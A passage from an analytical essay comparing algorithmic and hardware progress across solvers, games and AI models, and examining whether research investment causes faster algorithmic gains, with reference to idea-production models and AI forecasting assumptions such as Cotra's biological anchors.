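The other broad comparison, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), measured how well actual programs performed in logical satisfiability, game playing, factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace usually estimated total progress and subtracted the part that faster hardware would explain. She concluded that in many of these areas, the gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

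Grace warned that this probably overstates progress in general. People tend to write about problems where progress is rapid, and they can only measure it where a benchmark exists. Some authors also have a reason to make progress look fast. Her figures for physics came from a report that argued for more large-scale simulation. The report attributed a thousandfold gain in simulating magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995 to hardware, and a further ten-million-fold gain to algorithms.

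Grace's data on satisfiability (SAT) show how much estimates of progress depend on the choice of examples. A SAT solver looks for true or false values for a set of variables that make a logical formula true. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive solver competitions between 2007 and 2011. These times fell by 19% a year on average, so speed doubled about every 3.2 years, well behind Moore's law. By contrast, a researcher who wanted to illustrate rapid progress listed a problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold gain on unknown hardware. Grace notes that her averaging method somewhat understates the competition results, but this could not explain such a large gap.

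Harder problems also improved faster within the competitions. Times fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second and by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. The accuracy threshold has a similar effect on estimates for image classifiers.

Grace hoped to learn how much improvement a year of a skilled person's time produces, but found effort much harder to measure than results. Her scattered notes on effort do not suggest a close link between a domain's budget and its progress.

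- Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is the standard unit of handicap. Hardware seemed to explain around half of this. Individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most of the programs.
- Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, and again hardware seemed to explain about half. Robert Houdart developed Houdini, the top-rated program in 2013, by himself. He credited open-source programs for many of his techniques, so his own time understates the effort behind it.
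- Information extraction, in which a program pulls facts out of news stories, received at least 20 years of intensive study. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told a colleague of Grace's that one doctoral student's program had reached about 40% accuracy in 1979, while the best systems 35 years later were in the mid-60s. He stressed that the two figures came from very different tests.

Machine translation shows the risk of drawing strong conclusions from slow periods. Davis described researchers around 2010 who struggled to gain two points on BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality. A 2013 comparison of funding with progress would have made translation look like a poor investment. Neural networks then took over, and Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match an early neural system fell 61-fold in three years.

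Grace gives a series of spending figures for only one area. US Department of Defense funding for biometrics rose from $376.8 million in 2007 to $769.7 million in 2011, and face recognition improved over roughly the same decade. But the money also paid for other kinds of biometrics, and the error rates don't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms rather than more data or computation. There is also no comparison area where funding stayed flat.

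### Old and new software on the same machines

Researchers can measure algorithmic gains directly by running surviving old programs and new ones on the same computer. The longest such record is for mixed-integer programming (MIP). A MIP solver finds the best plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. Linear programming is the easier version without the whole-number requirement.

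Robert Bixby, the head of the solver company Gurobi, tested successive commercial solvers on 1,892 practical problems. Hernandez and Brown plotted his results by release date and found that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. This is a total gain of about 680,000x, while they put the gain from Moore's law at 1,500x. They knew of no related field where algorithms had improved as much. They also noted that linear programming, unlike some of Grace's other examples, had long attracted commercial interest, so this case supports the idea that algorithms outpace hardware where investment is high.

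Bixby had an incentive to show fast progress, as Hernandez and Brown note. But he stopped each attempt after 30,000 seconds, which made the slow early solvers look faster than they were and so reduced the measured gain.

Algorithms' lead over hardware depends heavily on how hardware gains are measured, and ranges from less than 1.4-fold to 450-fold across the two comparisons. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives the smaller lead. It cites a software gain of 780,000x between 1991 and 2015, close to the figure from Bixby's data, and a hardware gain of 570,000x between 1993 and 2015. Moore's law would have given only about 2,000x over those 22 years, so the larger hardware figure must include something besides denser chips, most likely machines with many more processors.

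Much of the algorithmic gain came from applying old mathematics. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes an almost tenfold speedup between two consecutive versions of a commercial solver, which Bixby's chart labels "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The newer version added cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Mathematicians had worked on these since the 1950s. Commercial investment may have been essential to this jump, but it paid for implementing ideas from earlier research.

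*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) found that hardware became about 20 times faster at running solvers over that period. This is far below the roughly 700x that Moore's law implies for transistor counts, probably because solvers do much of their work in sequence and gain little from extra processor cores. The paper estimates that algorithms improved more than hardware for mixed-integer programming (about 50x) but less for linear programming (about 9x), which is an easier problem.

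Individual results vary very widely around these averages. Koch and colleagues think the averages considerably understate the gain from algorithms, because the old solvers could not solve many problems that now take seconds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from algorithms and hardware since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. Koch and colleagues' total of 1,000x is at the bottom of that range.

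Even so, a 50x gain over 19 years means a doubling only every 3.4 years, against 13 months in Bixby's data. The test problems differ, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks. If it is real, a loss of commercial interest does not seem to be the cause. According to GAMS's *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022), companies that specialise in continuous improvement now dominate both linear and mixed-integer solvers. (GAMS itself sells optimisation software.)

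Linear programming further weakens the case that investment explains the pace of algorithmic progress. Bixby's figures, as Grace reports them, show a 3,300x gain from algorithms in one class of linear programs up to 2004, compared with 1,600x from hardware, but little further algorithmic gain by 2011. The same companies sell solvers for linear and mixed-integer programming, so a difference in their overall funding cannot explain why linear programming stalled while mixed-integer programming kept improving. They may have moved staff to mixed-integer programming, but it is at least as likely that linear programming had fewer improvements left to find.

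Investment seems to help newcomers catch up quickly. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists new solvers from Cardinal Operations in 2019, Alibaba in 2020, Huawei in 2021 and 2024, and Lenovo in 2022. Some soon ranked among the best on public benchmarks. But newcomers can draw on decades of published work, so we can infer little from their success about how investment affects the pace of progress at the frontier.

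A better test may be to compare solvers for linear and nonlinear mixed-integer problems. GAMS notes that work on solvers for mixed-integer problems with nonlinear constraints is still largely academic, unlike work on their linear counterparts. Running old and new solvers of both kinds on the same machines would compare progress on two related problems with different sources of funding. The problems would still differ in mathematical difficulty, but they should differ less than, say, chess and factoring.

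### The SAT time leap and computer chess

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran both old and new SAT solvers on both old and new computers. The old solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and the new ones from 2016 to 2019. The old machine was a 1999 Pentium III and the new one a 2019 Xeon. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. On average, three solvers from each period solved this many:

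| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer beat old solvers on the new one by 94 problems to 80. The two sides tie at 124 if each is credited with every problem that at least one of its three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

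Better hardware alone added 27 problems and better solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138, about twice the sum. Averaging each change's contribution over the two possible orders of making them, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image classifiers, credits algorithms with 55% of the gain and hardware with 45%.

One reason may be that programmers design solvers for the machines of their day. MapleSat19 won the main 2019 competition and solved the most problems on the new computer, but on the 1999 computer it did worse than an old solver did on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its data structures and tuning depend on modern hardware. If so, some of the apparent gain from hardware depended on new software, and vice versa.

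The experiment is a limited measure of pace. It counts solved problems rather than computation, so it does not give a doubling time. Fichte and colleagues had to choose problems that were not too easy for new solvers or too hard for old ones, and they could use only old solvers that still ran. They excluded solvers that use many processors in parallel, which would have favoured new hardware.

Hardware has probably contributed more than software to the progress of chess programs. Erdil and Besiroglu report that a 2022 analysis by Adamczewski found hardware roughly twice as important. Grace's estimate of about half each was very noisy, so the two estimates are not far apart, and neither implies that algorithms improved faster than hardware.

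| Problem | Period | Algorithmic gain | Hardware gain | What is known of investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | 21 years | about 680,000x | about 1,500x (Moore's law) | long commercial interest | Hernandez and Brown |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | about 50x | about 20x | specialised companies dominate | Koch and colleagues |
| Linear programming | up to 2004 | 3,300x | 1,600x | long commercial interest | Grace |
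| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | about 9x | about 20x | specialised companies dominate | Koch and colleagues |
| SAT solving | about 2000–2019 | 55% of the extra problems solved | 45% | regular competitions, no spending figures | Fichte and colleagues |
| Chess | four decades to 2013 | about half of progress | about half | one person wrote the top program of 2013 | Grace |
| Chess | historical record | about one third | about two thirds | no spending figures | Erdil and Besiroglu |
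| Go | three decades to 2013 | about half of progress | about half | individuals, pairs and university groups | Grace |
| Median textbook problem, n = 1 million | since 1940 | 15% a year | faster than 28% a year | none | Sherry and Thompson |

Algorithms have most clearly outpaced hardware in mixed-integer programming, which has had commercial backing throughout. Linear programming had the same backing, but its algorithms improved more slowly than hardware after 2001. Go and chess programs came largely from small teams, yet algorithms still seem to account for a third to a half of their progress. With so few cases, measured in such different units, a modest effect of investment could easily go undetected.

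### Prices of AI systems

The published prices of commercial AI systems offer another way to compare tasks. One can track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score on a test of coding, mathematics or general knowledge. If investment speeds up algorithmic progress, prices should fall fastest for the tasks on which AI companies spend the most, which are probably coding and mathematics.

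Prices mix several things together, however. Companies usually charge per token, so the cost of completing a task breaks down roughly as follows:

cost of a task = tokens used × (operations per token / operations per dollar) × markup

Only some of the changes that affect the price of using an AI model are algorithmic. Better hardware performs more operations per dollar, smaller models need fewer operations per token, and competition lowers the markup. Models that reason at length before answering use more tokens.

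Suppose the price per token at a given coding score falls 12-fold in a year, but the cheaper model uses three times as many tokens to do the same work. The cost of the task falls only 4-fold. If chips deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and the seller's price falls from twice its costs to 1.5 times its costs, these two changes together account for a factor of 2. Better algorithms, better data and everything else account for the remaining factor of 2.

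Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove some of these influences in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They studied openly available models, which any company may run, because competition should keep markups on them low. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3x a year, according to the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (revised February 2026). This is about twice the yearly gain in computation per dollar, so it supports the first proposition for language models as a whole.

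The essay accepts the 3x but attributes most of it to distillation, in which small models learn from the output of ever better large ones. The small model is cheap to run, but its price per token does not show what it cost to train the large model first. A fall in price is therefore poor evidence of a fall in the computation needed to reach a capability from scratch. (The essay's author disclaims any experience of training language models, so this is an informed outsider's explanation rather than a measurement.)

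Even training costs can fall steeply without much change in the learning algorithm. The same essay roughly breaks down the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 into 6x from hardware, 8x from better data, 2.5x from engineering for particular chips and 5x from improvements in the learning algorithm. On a logarithmic scale, the learning algorithm accounts for about a quarter of the fall. These factors are guesses, chosen to show that such a breakdown is plausible.

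A single average like 3x a year cannot show whether prices fell faster in coding and mathematics than in less funded tasks. Comparing two tasks over the same months would largely remove the effect of cheaper hardware, because a general-purpose model runs on the same chips and usually has the same price per token for every task. It would remove the effect of markups less completely, since the cheapest model may differ between tasks.

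Other differences would remain, including the choice of score. When only the most expensive model can reach a score, the price of reaching it can fall a long way as soon as a smaller model catches up. The price has less room to fall if cheap models reached that score years ago. Tests of coding and mathematics are often newer and harder than tests of general knowledge, so their prices could fall faster for this reason alone. The number of tokens used also matters. Long reasoning helps particularly with mathematics and code, so comparing prices per token, rather than the full cost of each answer, will exaggerate the saving there.

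The third is spending on data, where investment may have a direct effect. According to the essay, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on material written by human experts. If they buy mostly solutions to coding and mathematics problems, small models will improve fastest at those tasks. Investment would then have caused the faster fall in price, but by buying better data for one task rather than a better algorithm.

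### Matching progress with investment

None of these studies pairs a rate of algorithmic progress with the amount invested in the same task. Sherry and Thompson report rates for 110 problems but no measure of effort. Grace collected mostly results, and the solver studies indicate broadly who paid for the work but give no budgets. Prices show what customers pay, but companies keep most of their spending on each task private.

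The textbook survey would be the easiest to extend. One could count the papers or researchers working on each family in each decade and check whether the busier families improved faster afterwards. The count would need to include failed attempts, because otherwise a family with many published improvements would appear to have received more effort simply because it improved. It would also need to exclude families whose algorithms are already the best possible, since more effort could not improve them.

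## Whether investment causes faster algorithmic progress

Even if well-funded tasks improve faster, funding may not be the reason. At least four mechanisms could produce this pattern, and several may operate at once.

| Explanation | Why funding and fast progress would go together | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort produces ideas | More researchers and more experiments lead to more improvements | Progress speeds up after a funding increase that had nothing to do with the task's promise |
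| Money follows progress | Funders choose tasks that already give results | Progress speeds up before the money arrives, and accidental changes in funding have no effect |
| Only popular tasks get measured | Researchers seldom keep long records for neglected tasks, so nobody sees their gains | A random sample of neglected tasks turns out to improve just as fast |
| Funded tasks use larger training runs | Some improvements save more computation at larger scales | The difference between tasks disappears when all of them use the same training budget |

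In image classification, money seems to have followed progress, at least partly. Hernandez and Brown write that AlexNet "kicked off the wave of interest in neural networks", so a breakthrough came before much of the investment. They also concede that heavily funded problems may be "quite biased towards ones we're making progress on". The investment figures they cite, including a rise in US government contract spending on AI from about $150 million to $728 million between 2012 and 2018, cannot show whether money or progress came first after AlexNet, because they are not broken down by task. Even yearly investment figures for image classification would leave some doubt, since investors who expect progress may fund a field just before advances that would have happened anyway.

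Measurement bias is harder to assess, because by definition the relevant tasks have no records. Nearly half of Sherry and Thompson's textbook problems barely improved, which suggests that not all obscure problems make rapid progress unseen. But popularity can also distort the record of a single task. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho points out that developers can train models to do well on familiar tests in ways that don't carry over to real use. Progress will then look fastest wherever there is a well-known test. He thinks this warrants only slightly more scepticism, because models do generalise to some extent.

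Gundlach and colleagues' results for language models suggest that larger training runs explain the pattern. If they do, investment still causes the measured gain, but by paying for chips rather than research.

### The standard model of research

Economists usually describe the link between effort and ideas with a model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software as well as to whole economies:

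growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

- A is the level of technology, which here means algorithmic efficiency.
- I is research effort at a given moment, such as the number of researchers.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- λ describes how well simultaneous efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is less than 1, they partly duplicate each other's work, which is why *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter".
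- β describes how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given effort can achieve.

Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate g_I, and β is positive. If efficiency grows very fast, A^(−β) shrinks faster than I^λ rises, so progress slows down. If efficiency grows very slowly, the opposite happens and progress speeds up. The growth rate of efficiency, g_A, settles where the two effects cancel, which means that β × g_A = λ × g_I. Dividing by β gives the main result:

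g_A = r × g_I, where r = λ / β

In the long run, then, efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort, where r is the returns to research. (These are continuous growth rates, so a quantity that doubles in a year has a rate of ln 2, or 0.69.) This also means that doubling the total effort ever spent on a task eventually multiplies its efficiency by 2^r.

The formula for long-run growth does not include the level of effort. In the simplest case, λ, β and r are all 1. If effort then stays constant and efficiency takes one year to double, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that four. If effort instead doubles every year, efficiency eventually doubles every year too. A task that always has ten times the effort of another ends up ten times as efficient, but its efficiency grows no faster.

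A sudden increase in effort speeds up progress until improvements become harder to find. The tasks behind the 2020 claim may have improved quickly because their funding had only recently increased. Under the model, their progress would slow if funding levelled off, even at a high level.

All this depends on β being positive. If β were zero, improvements would never get harder, and constant effort would sustain constant growth indefinitely. Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth assumes that β is zero. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2018 review of many estimates that found weakly diminishing returns to a growing stock of ideas, which suggests that β is positive, though perhaps small.

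Estimates of λ for national economies are mostly well below 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists studies in which the response of research output to research input ranges from 0.10 to 0.85. With a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 41% at first.

Spending affects results less directly than research effort does. When a field is already large, extra money partly raises researchers' pay instead of adding effort, and the people it attracts may be less productive than those already there. Doubling AI research budgets could therefore increase I by much less than a factor of two.

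### Hardware progress also depends on research effort

Chip companies have had to spend more and more to keep Moore's law going, so it isn't a natural background rate against which to judge what investment in algorithms achieves. Hernandez and Brown quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the regular doubling of transistor density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

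The 2020 claim therefore compares two research programmes that have both grown. If the 18-fold increase took about 45 years, chip research grew by 6.6% a year while transistor density grew by 41% a year. Dividing the continuous growth rate of density by that of research gives an r of roughly 5.

This figure depends on who counts as a chip researcher. Erdil and colleagues cite a critique by Guzey and others, who argue that measuring effort in other reasonable ways changes Bloom's findings, especially for Moore's law.

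### Estimates of the returns to research

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four kinds of software. They measured effort by using OpenAlex, a database of research publications, to count the people who had published papers on each subject. They had only one long-run rate of progress for each field, so they combined it with deliberately vague assumptions about the likely values of λ and β.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Growth in authors per year | r, central estimate | 90% interval |
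|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 89% | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 58% | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solving | 24 months | 9% | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 76 months | 8% | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

(The growth in authors follows from the simpler estimates of r in the same paper, which divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, efficiency means needing fewer trials.)

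Fields improved faster when their number of authors grew faster. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of progress with investment across tasks, and it fits the model's prediction that progress depends on growth in effort. It also suggests why vision algorithms improved faster than chips. The estimated returns to research are lower for vision than for chips, but the number of vision authors grew more than ten times as fast as the number of chip researchers. If it had also grown by only 6.6% a year, an r of 1.4 would have produced a gain of about 10% a year, far below Moore's law.

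Four fields are too few to establish a pattern, however, and many researchers may have entered computer vision because it was progressing. The number of authors grew at almost the same rate in SAT solving and linear programming, yet SAT solvers improved about three times as fast. Even that difference is uncertain, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the 24-month figure for SAT rather than measuring it directly. They combined the finding by Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware with the usual assumption that hardware performance doubles every two years.

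The choice of whom to count matters most in young fields. The number of people working specifically on deep learning for vision started very small, so it grew much faster than the number of computer scientists overall. A broader count would show slower growth in effort and therefore a higher r. Erdil and colleagues did not have enough data to say which count was right.

#### Chess, where the data are better

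Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They converted the program's playing strength into savings in computation, treating about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers try out proposed changes.

They estimate λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. Dividing the average growth rates instead would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. That shortcut works well only when effort and efficiency have both grown steadily. The figures for Moore's law and for language models also use it, so they could have an error of the same size.

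Stockfish is also one of the few cases in which the data provide some evidence that effort matters. If testing had no effect on progress, a result this strong would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The model also predicted the last fifth of the data slightly better when it included effort. But developers may run more tests because they have promising ideas.

The usual way to deal with this is to find an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing the amount of effort. A power cut that halved the number of tests for a month might be an example. Erdil and colleagues looked for a suitable instrument and did not find one.

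The same method did not detect a clear effect of researcher numbers on productivity in the US economy. The estimate of r was about 0.25, but a standard test could not rule out that researchers had no effect (p = 0.13). The effect is hard to detect because productivity and researcher numbers both rose smoothly from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. For separating λ from β, 66 years of such data are about as informative as three independent observations. Research on language models has also grown quickly and fairly steadily so far, over a much shorter period.

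#### Language models

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r for language models at about 1. They want to know whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating their own progress, which depends partly on r. For the growth of effort, they average the growth of each input, weighted by its share of research spending:

g_I = (staff share × staff growth) + (experiment share × experiment growth) + (AI labour share × AI labour growth)

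AI labour here means the computing power a company uses to run AI models as research assistants. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew 2–3x a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3x a year. Since the spending shares are unknown, Cunningham and colleagues assume that total effort tripled each year. They also take algorithmic efficiency to have grown 3x a year, based on the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Because the two rates are equal, r is 1.

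Each of these inputs is open to dispute. If software progress is 10x a year, as Ho now guesses, the same calculation gives an r of 2.1. Ho also gives a reason to lower the estimate, which is that models of this kind count gains from larger training runs as the result of research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training computation stayed constant, which would halve r. With these adjustments, r could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.

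OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues infer that research effort is now growing much faster than their calculation assumes. If algorithmic efficiency does not also start growing faster over the next few years, that would be evidence that r is lower than they thought or that something else limits progress.

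### Whether researchers need more computing power for experiments

One such limit may be the computing power available for testing ideas. If researchers can make up for a lack of chips by designing better experiments, hiring more researchers will speed up progress even when the supply of chips is fixed. If they can't, the extra researchers will mostly wait for computing time.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of computation to staff by σ%. Computation and staff are substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning each can readily replace the other, and complements if σ is below 1, meaning each is of limited use without the other. If σ is zero, a company needs them in fixed proportions.

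*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and two versions of the model gave opposite answers.

| What researchers combine with their labour | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Interpretation |
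|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, counted in operations | 2.58 | 0.34 | Strong substitutes |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Strong complements |

(A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

The answers differ because the price of an operation fell steeply while the largest models grew even faster. As computation became cheaper relative to wages, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of computation for labour. But the price of an experiment near the size of the latest model rose faster than wages. Companies kept running these experiments even though labour had become cheaper by comparison, which suggests that labour was not a good replacement for them.

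The estimate for large experiments rests on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they set it at one third of training computation for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. Training computation also appears on both sides of the equation, which makes a close statistical fit partly automatic. They acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much over time.

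The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computation for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The definitions may differ, but nine to one is far from one to three. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to the initial training of language models that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 adopted, and adds up the computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. That is about 150 times as much as AlexNet used, but well within the reach of a small research group.

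About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used a negligible number of operations but ran on a machine capable of 50,000 trillion operations a second.

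Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the computation used to develop new algorithmic inventions grew 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x), excluding those that needed almost none. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were spending more on experiments. If computation use kept growing at this rate, the median invention, with the same exclusion, would take 10^24 operations by 2028. Researchers with access to more chips tend to use them, so the trend does not show that inventions now need this much computation.

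His method also leaves out most of the cost of finding out what works. He doesn't count failed experiments or later tests at larger scales, and he has no data from companies that keep their methods secret. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Identifying a useful technique among the many that fail in large models may cost much more than inventing it.

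If so, Barnett and Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate could both be right. Researchers on a neglected task could invent methods on a small budget, but they would have trouble showing that the methods work in large models. This difficulty should matter less for tasks that small models can already do well.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies test the effect of investment directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing power and comparing their progress. Random allocation would ensure that funding did not depend on how promising a team's work was. Because the experiment would be expensive, they also propose using AI agents in place of human staff, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

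### Spillovers between tasks

So far the model has treated each task as if it had to pay for its own ideas. To allow for borrowing, one can add a share s of the effort that goes into related tasks:

effective effort = own effort + s × effort on related tasks

Suppose a neglected task has one unit of research effort that never grows, while related tasks have 1,000 units that double every year. If only 1% of the outside effort is useful to the neglected task, it still contributes ten times as much as the task's own researchers. The total effort benefiting the task then grows by 91% in the first year, and its annual growth rate approaches 100% after that. The neglected task will be less efficient than the well-funded ones, but its efficiency will grow almost as fast.

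If spillovers are this strong, investment can cause nearly all algorithmic progress even though comparing tasks by their own funding shows no effect. Estimates of r for a single task are also unreliable, because they relate its gains to only part of the effort behind them. Bloom and colleagues gave up on measuring the returns to research on lighting because the falling price of light depended partly on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to count all the relevant research.

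Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. The number of tests on Fishtest is a poor measure of the effort behind that jump, because most neural network research had nothing to do with chess programs.

General learning methods have spread widely in other areas too. Forethought's essay distinguishes a trained network, which usually does badly outside the task it learned, from the method used to train it, which often transfers well. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero method can learn both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Much of the ImageNet gain came from similarly general techniques.

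Organisations also borrow from one another within a single task. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3. He suspects even this overstates the company's share, because developers tend to cite their own work. A company's research budget is therefore a poor measure of the research its models depend on.

The evidence against strong spillovers comes mainly from tasks that differ from well-funded ones in size or the data they need. For instance, Karpathy's rebuilt postcode reader was too small to benefit from several modern techniques.

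Reasoning is a less clear case. Hernandez and Brown feared that general techniques might help little with it, but Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of about 10x on difficult science and mathematics tests. Developers achieved this with training methods aimed specifically at reasoning, which have since become a major focus of the leading companies. A lagging task can therefore catch up, but this case doesn't establish that reasoning would have done so without targeted investment.

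Progress may also be concentrated in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as coding and many parts of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broader ones that most economic work requires. They think AI systems could rapidly become better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other tasks, particularly if those tasks lack suitable data.

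Data is probably the main obstacle to spillovers, because data collected for one task is often of little use for another. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's "Project Mercury", which reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations for AI systems. Those demonstrations should help with financial modelling, but there is little reason to expect them to help with a task like repairing machinery. Developers working on a neglected task can use the latest training methods for free, but they may still have to pay for data specific to that task, and data mattered more than methods in Patel and Han's experiments.

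## What forecasting models have assumed

AI forecasters have to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress and decide whether it should depend on investment. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s started from the ImageNet result and lowered it, largely because image classification was so well studied. The resulting rate was much too low. The forecast also left investment out of the rate, but it is harder to tell whether that was a mistake, because investment has grown ever since.

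### Cotra's discount on the ImageNet rate

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to remake the economy. She guessed how much computation training such a system would have taken with 2020 methods, using "biological anchors" such as the computation a human brain performs. She then projected spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency to find when the training run would become affordable. Her median estimate was about 2050.

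Cotra says she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's halving times for ImageNet (16 months) and mixed-integer programming (13 months). For Grace's six domains, she used another researcher's summary, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She thought these rates were probably too fast for transformative AI. The benchmarks were narrow and well defined, and large groups of researchers could work on them directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on reducing the cost of training one, and the gains would have to carry over from other research. Such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

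On this reasoning, the 2020 claim about investment is grounds for forecasting slower algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the computation required would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, a gain of 1.2x to 1.4x a year, so algorithms would at best keep pace with Moore's law. She also capped the total further gain at between 100x and 100,000x.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that in 2025 John Crox compared the rates chosen by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model built on hers, with figures from Epoch AI. Epoch AI based those figures on data since 2020 and on companies' plans.

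| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training computation | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8x is 3.6x divided by 1.3x. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic rate accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. Over five years, 1.3x a year compounds to less than 4x, while 3x a year compounds to 243x.

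Most of Cotra's error came from using image classification as the starting point, and less of it came from the discount. Using the ImageNet rate of 1.68x unchanged would have closed less than a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3x.

Astral Codex Ten offers a partial explanation, which is that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while progress is faster on hard tasks. But Erdil and Besiroglu's halving times differed little except near the limit of what networks could do. The 3x figure also includes gains from better training data, and probably some from larger training runs. The ImageNet comparison left out most of both because it held the data fixed and the target low.

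A commenter on Astral Codex Ten defends Cotra by arguing that no other study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. She knew of Grace's survey, but its slower rates would have lowered her estimate further.

Her argument about direct work looks weaker in hindsight. It applies to a goal that researchers can approach only through other tasks, but companies later built general-purpose language models and worked directly on their efficiency, with far more money than image classification had attracted. Anyone who accepts that investment speeds up algorithmic progress should therefore have adjusted the ImageNet rate upwards, though in 2020 that would have required forecasting where the money would go.

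### Rates that depend only on the date

In Cotra's model, algorithmic efficiency rises over time until it reaches a cap. Spending determines how much physical computation a developer can buy, but it doesn't affect how fast algorithms improve.

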